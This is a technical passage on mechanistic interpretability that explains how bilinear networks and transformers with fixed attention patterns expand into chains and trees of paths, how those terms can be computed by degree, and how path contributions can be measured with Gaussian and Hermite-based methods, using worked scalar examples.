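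In the three-token example, the second run gives x₃. Both heads read only the raw inputs during that run, so their saved outputs are 0.5x₂ and 0.2x₂. The third run adds these outputs and gives x₃ + 0.7x₂. During the third run, the second head reads a stream that includes the first head's output, so the fourth run adds the missing 0.1x₁. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures what each order contributes.

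Elhage and colleagues describe the marginal effect of the virtual heads in the two-layer model as "pretty small". They conclude that people trying to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. The test does not measure Q- or K-composition, because the saved attention patterns already include the first layer's effect on them. Removing the virtual heads therefore doesn't change where the induction heads attend.

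The result also comes from one small model, and Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger ones. The number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the depth, and the number of three-head combinations with the cube. A virtual head might also suit a minor task that would waste a full head's capacity, such as tracking whether a text is in the past or present tense.

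*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also fixed the attention patterns, but then ablated one head at a time instead of ablating terms. Removing the first head in the example deletes both 0.5x₂ and 0.1x₁, since both paths go through it, whereas the order-by-order method can remove 0.1x₁ alone.

### Chains and trees

When attention patterns are held fixed, a path through attention layers is a chain that starts from one copy of the input and, at each layer, either bypasses the layer or goes through one of its heads. Taylor points out that a network can copy its stream any number of times and stay linear if it only adds the copies together. Multiplying copies raises the degree. A bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its stream, and each copy can take its own route through the earlier layers, so the paths are trees.

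With attention patterns held fixed, every chain of heads has degree 1, however many heads it contains. Doubling the input therefore doubles every term and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. In a bilinear network, each additional layer applied along a path raises its degree, so doubling the input increases higher-degree terms by a larger factor than lower-degree ones.

Chains are also easier to write down, because a chain's matrices multiply into a single matrix however many heads it goes through. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues estimate that the expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is unwieldy but still only one entry per pair of tokens. A path of degree 2 needs an entry for every combination of two input tokens and one output token, or 125 trillion entries, and each additional leaf multiplies that number by 50,000.

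The number of chains grows exponentially with depth, as (1 + H)ᴸ for L layers, while the number of trees grows doubly exponentially. With 12 heads per layer, going from five layers to six raises the number of chains from 371,293 to about 4.8 million. In a bilinear network, the same step raises the number of trees from about 3.3 million to more than 10 trillion. These counts split each attention layer into heads but leave each bilinear layer whole. Splitting bilinear layers into hidden units, their closest equivalent to heads, would widen the gap. Two layers of 2,048 units have about 8.6 billion ordered trees.

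A bilinear network can be made to look like a set of chains in the same way as a transformer, by recording part of the computation and holding it fixed. Suppose one run records the left factor of every layer, Lh, and a second run reuses it. Each layer then multiplies the right factor by known numbers and is linear. In the scalar network at x = 2, the recorded factors are 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the first layer and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the second, so

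h₂ = (1 + 0.8)(1 + 1)x = x + x + 0.8x + 0.8x.

The four chains contribute 2, 2, 1.6 and 1.6, which add up to 7.2 as the trees do, but they divide the total differently. The chain through layer 2 alone contributes 1.6, of which 0.8 is the quadratic term B₂(x, x) and 0.8 is half of the cubic term. The chain through both layers contributes the other half of the cubic term plus the quartic term. At x = −2, the recorded factors are −1 and 0, so these chains are valid only for the input that produced them, while the tree expansion, x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³ + 0.05x⁴, is valid for every x.

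Whether a network expands into chains or trees therefore depends partly on what the analyst holds fixed. An expansion into chains does not show how the input determines the multipliers.

### Adding a bilinear MLP

Sharkey combined the two kinds of path in a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear MLP. The attention patterns stay fixed, but the MLP is multiplied out in full. Take a single token, and let e be its embedding and aᵢ the vector that head i adds to its stream. The MLP receives e + Σᵢ aᵢ on both sides, and its output is

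B(e, e) + Σᵢ B(aᵢ, e) + Σᵢ B(e, aᵢ) + Σᵢ Σₖ B(aᵢ, aₖ).

The first term combines features of the current token with each other. The second and third groups combine the current token with information that a head has brought from elsewhere in the text. Symmetrising B makes these two groups equal. For example, if the current token is "good" and head i has brought information from an earlier "not", then B(aᵢ, e) can detect the combination "not good". The last group combines the outputs of two heads, or one head's output with itself, and can relate two earlier tokens to each other.

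With 12 heads, the MLP has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, the same as the number of paths through two attention layers. Both counts come from choosing twice among 13 options, the 12 heads and the skip connection. With two attention layers, the choices come one after the other, and the two attention patterns multiply into one. In the MLP, the choices are for the two sides of the same product, so each pattern applies to its own copy of the text. Adding the direct path and the 12 heads that bypass the MLP brings the total for the transformer to 182. To contribute to the predictions, the MLP terms must also pass through the final output matrix, which Sharkey's last equation leaves out.

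The three-token example shows the difference in degree. Keep the first head, and replace the second with a bilinear layer that squares its input and multiplies the result by 0.2. At the third token, the MLP receives x₃ + 0.5x₂, and the complete output is

x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2x₃² + 0.2x₂x₃ + 0.05x₂².

The product x₂x₃ combines the second and third groups, with 0.1 from each. No sum of chains could contain it.

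Elhage and colleagues could only partly expand transformers with ordinary MLPs into paths. They expanded the input to each neuron's activation function into one path from the embedding and one from each head. In a one-layer transformer, they could also follow the neuron's output linearly to the prediction. But they could not extend a path through the activation function itself, and in a deeper model each MLP layer would interrupt the paths again.

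### Multiplying out the attention pattern

The 182 terms still rely on fixed attention patterns. Removing that restriction would require the patterns themselves to be polynomials, and softmax prevents this. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) shows that the only polynomials a softmax layer can equal are affine, with only constant and linear terms. The layer averages values that are linear in its input, so its output grows at most in proportion to the input, whereas a polynomial of degree 2 or higher eventually grows faster. A layer with a fixed pattern is one example of the affine case. The limit applies to any attention rule that averages, including common approximations of softmax, but not to attention with unnormalised weights.

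Bilinear attention takes that way out. A head computes two scores for each pair of tokens, with separate query and key matrices, and uses their product as the weight without normalising it. The head's output at token i is

Σⱼ S₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) S₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼM.

Each term of this sum contains two copies of the attending token's vector and three of the source token's. Four of these five factors come from the two scores and the fifth from the moved vector xⱼM, so bilinear attention has degree 5, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note. In a tree diagram, each application of the head is a branch point with five branches. A stack of L such layers has degree 5ᴸ without skip connections. Adding skip connections to a two-layer stack produces terms of degrees 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25.

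Taylor counts the terms for two ordinary attention layers in the same way, but with one score instead of two, so each layer has three inputs: the attending side of the score, the source side, and the vectors it moves. If each layer is treated as a whole instead of split into heads, the first layer passes on two terms, the original input and its own output. The second layer keeps both and adds 2³ = 8 new ones, since each of its three inputs can be either term. That gives ten terms, compared with four when the attention patterns are fixed. Taylor warns that the ten terms do not add up exactly, because softmax does not act on each one separately. With bilinear attention the sum is exact, but two layers give 2 + 2⁵ = 34 terms, and a third raises the number to more than 45 million.

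Attention-only transformers thus have paths just as tangled as those of bilinear MLPs once nothing is held fixed. Taylor considers an expansion of this kind useful only if a few terms, preferably of low order, account for most of the output. This may be true of attention-only transformers because each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so heads in different layers can mostly avoid interacting. Taylor adds that this reasoning doesn't apply to MLPs. It is also not fully reliable for attention, because the heads of one layer together usually have about as many dimensions as the stream, so some heads in adjacent layers are bound to interact.

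Without softmax, no function is applied between the matrix multiplications, so a program can carry them out in any order. *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* describes an order in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The computation also grows with the cube of the head size, so for heads with 128 dimensions this order is more efficient only beyond about 16,000 tokens. The same algebra limits how varied the attention patterns can be. Before masking, a bilinear pattern has a rank of at most the square of the head size, while a softmax pattern can have full rank.

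### Linear in what?

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is linear in. It is the sum of all earlier layer outputs. But if someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and can change its output nonlinearly, so the final stream is not simply the old one plus v or some simple function of v. Hewitt also argues that being a sum does not distinguish networks with skip connections from those without them. Without skip connections, a layer's activations are still a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

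The objection is correct about ordinary transformers, and it holds for bilinear networks too. Suppose someone adds v to h₁ in the scalar network. The output h₂ then changes by

v + 0.4h₁v + 0.2v².

With v = 1, the change is 2.8 if the original input was 2 and 1.2 if it was −2, so the effect of v depends on the input. It is also not proportional to v. If a transformer's attention patterns were fixed, the effect would be proportional to v, but in a real transformer v can also change the patterns.

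A bilinear network gives a complete formula for the nonlinear effect of adding a vector v to the stream. The three parts of the change are v passing through the skip connection, v interacting with the existing stream, and v interacting with itself. Riggs makes a related point in the discussion of *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. The weights alone determine how an added vector interacts with itself and with known directions from earlier layers, but calculating its interaction with a particular input requires knowing that input.

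Hewitt's comparison with networks that lack skip connections also applies to the sum of layer outputs, not to the sum of paths. Removing the skip connections from a bilinear stack leaves a single tree, so the separate paths depend on the skip connections.

The path weights in a fully polynomial transformer are the same for every input, so one could compare two paths without running the model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose using their weight-based similarity measure for this, which would extend Elhage and colleagues' framework to deep models that may also include bilinear MLPs. They hope this will reveal mechanisms beyond the induction heads of two-layer attention-only models. So far they have used the measure on whole models and individual outputs. Their largest test compared 101 training checkpoints of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. The measure detected several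 distinct phases of training, while existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

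## How can the terms be computed without listing every path?

Each new layer of a bilinear network roughly squares the number of trees, so a deep network can have far too many to list and explain one by one. A sum of these trees can still take little computation.

### Redwood's attempt

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that Redwood Research's unpublished 2022 experiments ran into this problem. Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. The method rewrote a model as a sum of first-order terms, which show how individual words affect the prediction, and second-order, third-order and higher terms. Fifth-order terms already led to enormous tensor expressions, and the team wrote a lot of code to make them practical to compute.

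Greenblatt is a little more encouraging about bilinear transformers than Riggs, who predicted that the method would fail on them. According to Greenblatt, some of the models were polynomial, and the method worked better on these than on the standard architecture of the time because they were easier to decompose.

Much of the computation comes from keeping like terms separate. Multiplying out (1 + x)²⁰ gives more than a million terms, but collecting like terms leaves only 21 coefficients. Multiplying in one factor at a time and collecting like terms after each step avoids writing out the million terms. The same method works for a bilinear network.

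### Collecting terms by degree

Let hₗ⁽ᵈ⁾ be the degree-d part of the residual stream after ℓ layers. At the start, h₀⁽¹⁾ = x and all other parts are zero. The next layer multiplies every part by every other part, and degrees add, so

hₗ₊₁⁽ᵈ⁾ = hₗ⁽ᵈ⁾ + Σ Bₗ₊₁(hₗ⁽ᵃ⁾, hₗ⁽ᵇ⁾),

where the sum runs over all a and b with a + b = d. The first term on the right comes through the skip connection.

After one layer, the parts are x and B₁(x, x). From these, the second layer produces the terms of the two-layer expansion, already sorted by degree. In the scalar network from earlier, h₁ = x + 0.5x² and h₂ = h₁ + 0.2h₁², the input x = 2 gives the parts 2 and 2 after one layer. The second layer then gives

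- degree 1: 2
- degree 2: 2 + 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 2.8
- degree 3: 0.2 × (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 1.6
- degree 4: 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 0.8

A third layer, h₃ = h₂ + 0.1h₂², needs only these four numbers and not the trees behind them.

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | – | – | – | – | 7.2 |
| After layer 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.72 | 2.224 | 1.216 | 0.704 | 0.256 | 0.064 | 12.384 |

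For a five-layer network, the recursion computes 341 bilinear products in total instead of evaluating 3,263,442 trees. The number of degrees still doubles with each layer, so a 20-layer network has more than a million. But a part of degree d depends only on parts of degree d or lower in the previous layer, so the recursion can stop at a chosen degree K and still give the exact parts up to K.

Computing terms only up to degree K takes at most K(K − 1)/2 products per layer, one for each ordered pair of degrees that add up to K or less. In a network of 100 layers, fewer than 600 products cover every tree up to degree 4, including the 975,150 ordered trees of degree 4. The total computation is lower than the K² growth in pairs would imply, because the products share the matrix multiplications, which take most of the work. With K = 8 there are 28 pairs, but the layer applies each of its three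 matrices only seven times. For 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, the matrices take about 22 million multiplications and the 28 entry-by-entry products take about 57,000.

Theoretical computer scientists call this construction Strassen's homogenisation. *Derandomization from Algebraic Hardness* (2019) states it for any arithmetic circuit, meaning a calculation built from additions and multiplications. The construction replaces each step with one copy for each degree. *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (2026) uses a version that keeps the parts below a chosen degree separate and combines the rest into a single remainder. In a bilinear network, the remainder is the ordinary output minus the separate parts. In the three-layer example, the parts up to degree 3 add up to 7.92, so everything above degree 3 contributes 4.464. When the remainder is tiny compared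 with the output, subtraction loses accuracy, and it is better to carry the remainder through the layers as an extra part.

Biases add a degree-0 part, so a and b start from 0 instead of 1. Bilinear attention multiplies five factors instead of two, but a program can multiply them one at a time and collect terms by degree after each multiplication.

The recursion gives the value of each part at one input but not the part's weights, which can be too numerous to store. With 512 input variables, there are about 300 billion different products of five variables. Redwood's problem was closer to finding these weights, since Greenblatt wanted to see what the terms did across many texts.

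Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also use a shortcut to compare the weights of two deep networks. The comparison requires an inner product between tensors that are too large to build, so they use a recursion from Dooms and colleagues that keeps only a table of inner products between the outputs of one network's layer and those of the other's. Each layer's table is computed from the previous table and the two layers' weights. With the metric they choose, the final result equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random inputs, although the calculation uses no inputs.

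### The same recursion in Taylor-mode differentiation

Replacing x with tx multiplies the degree-d part by tᵈ. Along the line from zero through x, the stream is therefore an ordinary polynomial in one variable,

hₗ(tx) = t hₗ⁽¹⁾(x) + t² hₗ⁽²⁾(x) + t³ hₗ⁽³⁾(x) + …,

and the degree parts are its Taylor coefficients at t = 0. Tools for computing higher derivatives can find them without any code specific to bilinear layers.

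Taylor-mode automatic differentiation can compute the terms without listing every path. Machine-learning libraries usually compute derivatives by applying a rule to each operation in a program. Taylor mode also applies a rule to each operation, but its rules act on truncated Taylor series. For a product y = zw, the k-th coefficient of y is the sum of zⱼwₖ₋ⱼ over all j from 0 to k, which is the same as the degree recursion.

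*Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (Kelly, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) uses high-order derivatives to train networks that define differential equations. Computing the K-th derivative by differentiating repeatedly takes time exponential in K, because each round recomputes expressions from the previous ones. Taylor mode reuses those expressions and takes time proportional to K² or less. In the paper's experiments, it cut the running time by about a factor of ten even at K = 3.

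JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, has an experimental function called jet that does this. It returns derivatives, so the d-th derivative must be divided by d! to give the degree-d part. For the two-layer scalar network at x = 2, the first four derivatives with respect to t are 2, 5.6, 9.6 and 19.2, and dividing them by 1, 2, 6 and 24 gives the parts 2, 2.8, 1.6 and 0.8.

Taylor mode is not always faster in practice. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) reports that the standard version did not beat nested differentiation on operators from physics such as the Laplacian, but a modified version did. However, the Laplacian sums second derivatives over every coordinate direction, while the degree parts need only derivatives in the direction of x.

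### Jet expansions of other residual networks

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) uses truncated Taylor series, called jets, to split up residual networks with any smooth layers. When a layer receives a sum of earlier terms, the method expands the layer around each of those terms separately, rather than around zero, and takes a weighted average of the results. This turns a network of L blocks into a sum of 2ᴸ paths and a remainder.

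For example, at x = 2, the second layer of the scalar network receives 2 from the skip connection and 2 from the first layer, and it returns 0.2 × 4² = 3.2. With these two terms as centres and equal weights, jets of order 0, 1 and 2 give 0.8, 2.4 and 3.2. Order 2 is exact because the Taylor series of a bilinear layer ends there. But each centre then contributes 1.6, half of the layer's output, so the quadratic, cubic and quartic terms remain mixed. Chen and colleagues point out that one can separate the degrees within each path, but the number of paths then grows faster than exponentially. They leave this refinement to future work.

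In ordinary networks, the remainder generally does not vanish, however high the order. Chen and colleagues therefore present their expansion as a way to rewrite a network and treat the size of the remainder as an empirical question. On 100 example sentences, the cosine similarity between the expansions' outputs and those of several GPT models was high, often close to 1, though it varied by model.

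Chen and colleagues also avoid listing every path by evaluating only a few. A path without attention depends on a single token, so it can be run on the entire vocabulary without any input text. In OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, they found a path through one MLP that promotes the suffix "-ing". Using paths through single attention heads, they assigned roles to four heads, such as completing "for use" with "purposes". Removing a head always lowered the model's score for the expected tokens, by between 0.0001 and 0.157. They suggest that other components may do the same job, and that the chosen paths cover only part of what each head does. Even so, the smallest drops are a warning that an easily interpreted path can have almost no effect on the output.

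### Running the network at several scales

If changing the code is inconvenient, one can run the unmodified network on several multiples of x and solve for the parts. Each run gives one equation in the unknown parts, and there must be as many runs as unknowns. For the two-layer scalar network at x = 2, four runs are enough:

| Scale t | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 7.2 | 0 | 40.8 | 7.2 |

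Averaging the outputs at 1 and −1 cancels the odd degrees, so the parts of degree 2 and 4 add up to 3.6. Averaging the outputs at 2 and −2 gives 24, which is 4 times the degree-2 part plus 16 times the degree-4 part. Solving these two equations gives 2.8 for degree 2 and 0.8 for degree 4. Half the differences between the same pairs of outputs give two equations for the odd parts, which are 2 and 1.6. *Sums of products of polynomials in few variables* (2015) proves more generally that d + 1 runs are enough to recover any part of a polynomial of degree d.

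This method is prone to numerical error. At large scales, the highest-degree terms dominate the others, and at small scales they almost disappear, so the equations become hard to tell apart. The system's condition number measures how much solving it can magnify relative errors. *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (2017) reports a lower bound on this number, due to Beckermann, that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, whichever real scales one chooses.

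A five-layer network has degree 32, and a general polynomial of that degree has 33 coefficients. By the bound, the condition number is at least 4 × 10¹¹. Double precision has about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors can leave only about four correct digits, and single precision may leave none. Restricting the scales to positive numbers raises the bound to more than 10²³. With a sixth layer, the bound exceeds 10²³ even when negative scales are allowed.

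Complex scales can avoid the exponential growth. *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (2015) finds that the only exceptions to this growth are points spaced roughly evenly on or near the unit circle in the complex plane. A bilinear network only adds and multiplies, so it can take complex inputs. In the example, the scales 1, i, −1 and −i give the outputs 7.2, −2 + 0.4i, 0 and −2 − 0.4i. The degree-2 part is (7.2 − (−2 + 0.4i) + 0 − (−2 − 0.4i))/4 = 2.8. With these scales, solving for the parts is a discrete Fourier transform, which does not magnify errors. The points must be spread around the whole circle. *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices* (2026) shows that the exponential growth returns if they are spread over only an arc.

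This fixes the rounding problem but doesn't reduce the number of runs. With only four points, any degree-6 part would be included in the estimate for degree 2. A ten-layer network without biases needs 1,024 runs even to find only its quadratic part. The recursion would find that part with one product per layer.

### Grouping by layer

Degree does not show which layers a term uses. To find out, one can multiply each layer's output by its own marker variable:

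hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + tₗBₗ(hₗ₋₁, hₗ₋₁).

Every application of a layer now leaves one copy of that layer's marker in the term. For two layers, the output is

x + t₁B₁(x, x) + t₂B₂(x, x) + 2t₁t₂B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + t₁²t₂B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)).

Setting all markers to 1 gives the original network, and setting one to 0 deletes its layer. The markers can be treated as extra inputs, so the methods for separating degrees apply to them too. *Constant-depth circuits for polynomial GCD over any characteristic* (2025) states the evaluation method, which it credits to Michael Ben-Or, for the degree in any chosen subset of the variables.

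We can also group terms more coarsely, by which layers they use, regardless of how often they use each one. Running the network with different layers switched off gives enough information to compute the sum of each group. In the two-layer scalar network at x = 2, the output is 7.2 with both layers, 4 with only the first, 2.8 with only the second and 2 with neither. The terms that use both layers, which are the cubic and quartic terms, therefore add up to 7.2 − 4 − 2.8 + 2 = 2.4. A five-layer network has 32 such groups, which can be computed from 32 runs, compared with 26,795 merged trees.

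With two layers, the markers separate all five merged trees. With three, they sort 20 merged trees into 17 groups, so some trees still share a group. The degree-4 part of the three-layer scalar network, which is 2.224 at x = 2, contains two of these:

| Tree | Markers | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | t₁²t₂ | 0.8 |
| 4B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁(x, x))) | t₁t₂t₃ | 0.64 |
| B₃(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | t₁²t₃ | 0.4 |
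| 2B₃(B₁(x, x), B₂(x, x)) | t₁t₂t₃ | 0.32 |
| B₃(B₂(x, x), B₂(x, x)) | t₂²t₃ | 0.064 |

Both trees marked t₁t₂t₃ use each layer once, but they describe different computations. In the larger one, layer 2 uses the result of layer 1, and layer 3 uses the result of layer 2. In the smaller one, layers 1 and 2 work independently, and layer 3 multiplies their results. Only the individual trees show this difference. Evaluating any one tree takes little compute, since a tree of degree d needs at most d − 1 bilinear products, but it is hard to know which trees to look at.

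### What a group can hide

One could start with the degree parts, split the largest by layer, and examine individual trees only within the largest groups. This can miss trees that cancel each other. If the first two layers of the scalar network had weights 0.5 and −0.5, their quadratic trees would cancel for every input, leaving no quadratic part, but the layers would still produce a cubic part, −0.5x³.

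The highest degree is an exception because it contains only one tree. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) prove in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* that the highest-degree part of a polynomial residual network is, up to a constant factor, the same network without its skip connections and biases. Their layers apply a polynomial to each entry of Wh + b. If the polynomial is x², the layer is bilinear, with L equal to R and D equal to the identity matrix.

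For such squared layers without biases, Dahlgren and colleagues also prove that the network's function almost always determines every weight, up to the sign of each row of W. Squaring removes that sign, so the function determines the trees as well. For example, if the scalar network's layers have weights a and b, its coefficients are a + b = 0.7, 2ab = 0.2 and a²b = 0.05. The quadratic coefficient a + b does not determine a and b on its own, but dividing a²b by ab gives a = 0.5, and then b = 0.2. Information missing from the part of one degree can therefore be recovered from the other parts. The theorem assumes that the architecture is known and that each layer has as many hidden units as the stream has entries. It does not cover bilinear layers with separate L and R.

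Even a correctly isolated term may have no simple description. Greenblatt looked at many low-order terms in the "is" and "was" experiments and found a large collection of small heuristics. Some added up evidence from single words, and second-order terms then corrected the total. Capitalisation also changed how much attention a word received. Greenblatt found no concise way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

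## What does it mean for a path to carry most of the function?

In the scalar network x + 0.7x² + 0.2x³ + 0.05x⁴, the quartic path accounts for 0.16% of the function by one reasonable measure and 14% by another. Researchers use four main kinds of measure to answer different questions.

| Measure | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | How large are the path's coefficients, whatever the inputs? | Weights |
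| Expected squared output on Gaussian inputs | How large is the path's output if no input direction is special? | Weights, or random inputs |
| Variance on real data | How much does the path's output vary over the inputs the network receives? | Weights and data |
| Change in loss on removal | Does the path improve the predictions? | Weights, data and correct answers |

### What each measure responds to

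The size of the weights usually means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Dooms and colleagues use it to rank the hidden dimensions of a χ-net. Their error guarantee covers only this norm, and they leave a bound on the loss to future work. In the scalar network, the squared weights are 1, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.0025, so the direct path has 65% of their sum and the quartic path 0.16%.

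These shares depend on the units of the input. If we double the unit, the input becomes u = x/2 and the same function becomes 2u + 2.8u² + 1.6u³ + 0.8u⁴. The quadratic path now has the largest share, 52%, and the quartic path has 4.3%. Comparing weights across degrees therefore makes sense only if we know the typical size of the input.

Gaussian inputs supply a typical size. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, justify this choice by maximum entropy: among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian assumes the least additional structure. For a quadratic path with symmetrised interaction matrix A and independent standard normal inputs, the expected squared output is

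2‖A‖² + (tr A)²,

where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm and tr A, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first example in this reference, x₁² + 6x₁x₂ − 2x₂², has a squared norm of 1 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 23 and a trace of −1, which gives 47.

The trace can dominate the expected squared output when there are many inputs. For example, with 512 inputs, a matrix with 1/√512 in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere has norm 1 and an expected squared output of 514. A matrix with the same norm but zeros on the diagonal has an expected squared output of 2. The difference of 512 is the square of the first matrix's average output, which a bias could supply. The variance, which leaves out the average, is 2 for both matrices.

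Real data can give a very different result from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Suppose the scalar network's input is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Then x² and x⁴ equal 1 and x³ equals x, so the function reduces to 1.2x + 0.75. The quadratic path always outputs 0.7, so its variance is zero.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters for their weight-based similarity measure. They trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. The measure's correlation with the similarity of the networks' outputs exceeded 0.9 for eight distributions but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. Many weights had no influence on the answer in that case, but the measure still included them.

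Measuring on data has the opposite weakness, because it misses any behavior the data does not trigger. In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. They scored each measure by how sharply it separated the training checkpoints before and after this change. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, and comparing weights scored 0.24. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this required knowing about the diamond.

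Even after we choose the data, our conclusion can depend on how we measure differences. Belrose and Rigg approximated a small ReLU network with linear and quadratic functions throughout training. When they measured the share of variance that the approximations missed, the network appeared to become simpler during the first few hundred steps. That phase disappeared when they measured the difference between output probabilities instead.

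### Why the shares do not add up

If x is standard normal, the averages of x², x⁴, x⁶ and x⁸ are 1, 3, 15 and 105, and odd powers average to zero. The expected squares of the scalar network's four terms are therefore 1, 1.47, 0.6 and 0.2625, which add up to 3.3325, but the expected square of the whole function is 5.5825.

The difference comes from products of different terms. Squaring a sum produces every product of two terms, and the table shows their averages.

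| | x | 0.7x² | 0.2x³ | 0.05x⁴ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.7x² | 0 | 1.47 | 0 | 0.525 | 1.995 |
| 0.2x³ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.05x⁴ | 0 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.2625 | 0.7875 |

The off-diagonal entries add up to 2.25, or 40% of the total. Each comes from a pair of terms, and any rule for dividing it between the two is a convention. Without such a rule, "the quadratic path carries 26%" means only that the path's own expected squared output is 26% of 5.5825. The four terms' percentages, calculated this way, add up to 60%. When the paths' outputs mostly cancel, the off-diagonal entries have a negative sum and the percentages add up to more than 100%.

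### Regrouping by Hermite polynomials

The products would vanish if the terms were uncorrelated. Subtracting from each power of x the part that is predictable from lower powers makes them uncorrelated.

For a standard normal x, the best constant prediction of x² is its average, 1, which leaves x² − 1. The best prediction of x³ from lower powers is 3x, which leaves x³ − 3x. For x⁴, the best prediction is 6x² − 3, which leaves x⁴ − 6x² + 3. These remainders are the Hermite polynomials, and the order of each is its highest power. They are uncorrelated with each other. For orders 1 to 4, their expected squares are 1, 2, 6 and 24.

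Any polynomial can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. For example, x⁴ = He₄(x) + 6He₂(x) + 3, where Heₙ is the Hermite polynomial of degree n. Rewriting the scalar network's terms this way gives the following coefficients.

| | Constant | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| 0.7x² | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | – | – |
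| 0.2x³ | – | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | – |
| 0.05x⁴ | 0.15 | – | 0.3 | – | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.85 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Variance | – | 2.56 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Share of variance | – | 52.7% | 41.2% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The variance of each order is its squared total coefficient times the expected square of its Hermite polynomial. The variances add up to 4.86, and adding the squared constant, 0.7225, gives 5.5825 again. These shares do add up to 100%.

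The quartic path contributes to order 2 because x⁴ is large whenever x² is large, so a quadratic function can predict much of it. Three quarters of the path's variance is in order 2 and one quarter is in order 4. The cubic path likewise supplies 0.6 of the 1.6 in order 1. The 52.7% in order 1 is therefore how much of the network's behaviour a straight line can capture, not the direct path's share.

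For the same reason, dropping high Hermite orders differs from dropping high-degree paths. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that cutting off a Hermite expansion gives the best low-degree approximation in mean squared error. Here, the best quadratic approximation is x² + 1.6x − 0.15. Deleting the cubic and quartic paths leaves 0.7x² + x, which omits what those paths contribute to the lower Hermite orders.

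With several independent inputs, we multiply together one polynomial for each input. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) adds up the variance from all products with the same total degree to measure how nonlinear a function is. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) collects these products into tensors and defines an operator that extracts the part of a function with any chosen degree.

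A product has lower-order parts only when it repeats a variable. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ lies entirely in order 4, while x₁²x₂x₃ splits into (x₁² − 1)x₂x₃ and x₂x₃, which have orders 4 and 2. In the scalar network every factor is the same variable, so the overlap is the largest possible for a single product. But a path through a wide network sums many products, and the small contributions from repeated variables can accumulate, as they do in the 512-input matrix above.

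### Gaussian averages from the weights alone

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks 𝒜 and ℬ using a shortcut called the Gram recursion, which tracks a matrix G of inner products. G starts as the identity matrix at the input, and each bilinear layer then updates it in three steps.

1. Multiply G by the layers' input matrices in all four combinations: L_𝒜GL_ℬᵀ, R_𝒜GR_ℬᵀ, L_𝒜GR_ℬᵀ and R_𝒜GL_ℬᵀ.
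2. Multiply the first two results entry by entry, do the same with the last two, and add the two products. Including both products has the effect of symmetrising the layer.
3. Multiply by D_𝒜 on the left and D_ℬᵀ on the right. The result is the next G.

The trace of the last G is the inner product of the two networks. Dividing it by the norms of both networks gives tensor similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

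Comparing the first example layer with itself shows the arithmetic. L has rows (1, 2) and (1, 0), R has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and D is (1, 5). Step 2 gives a matrix with rows (11, 1) and (1, 1), and step 3 gives 11 + 5 + 5 + 25 = 46. This is twice the squared norm, which is 23, and it equals the variance of the layer's output on Gaussian inputs. The factor of 2 cancels in the similarity. The expected square of the output is 47 because it also includes the squared trace of the interaction matrix, which the three steps leave out.

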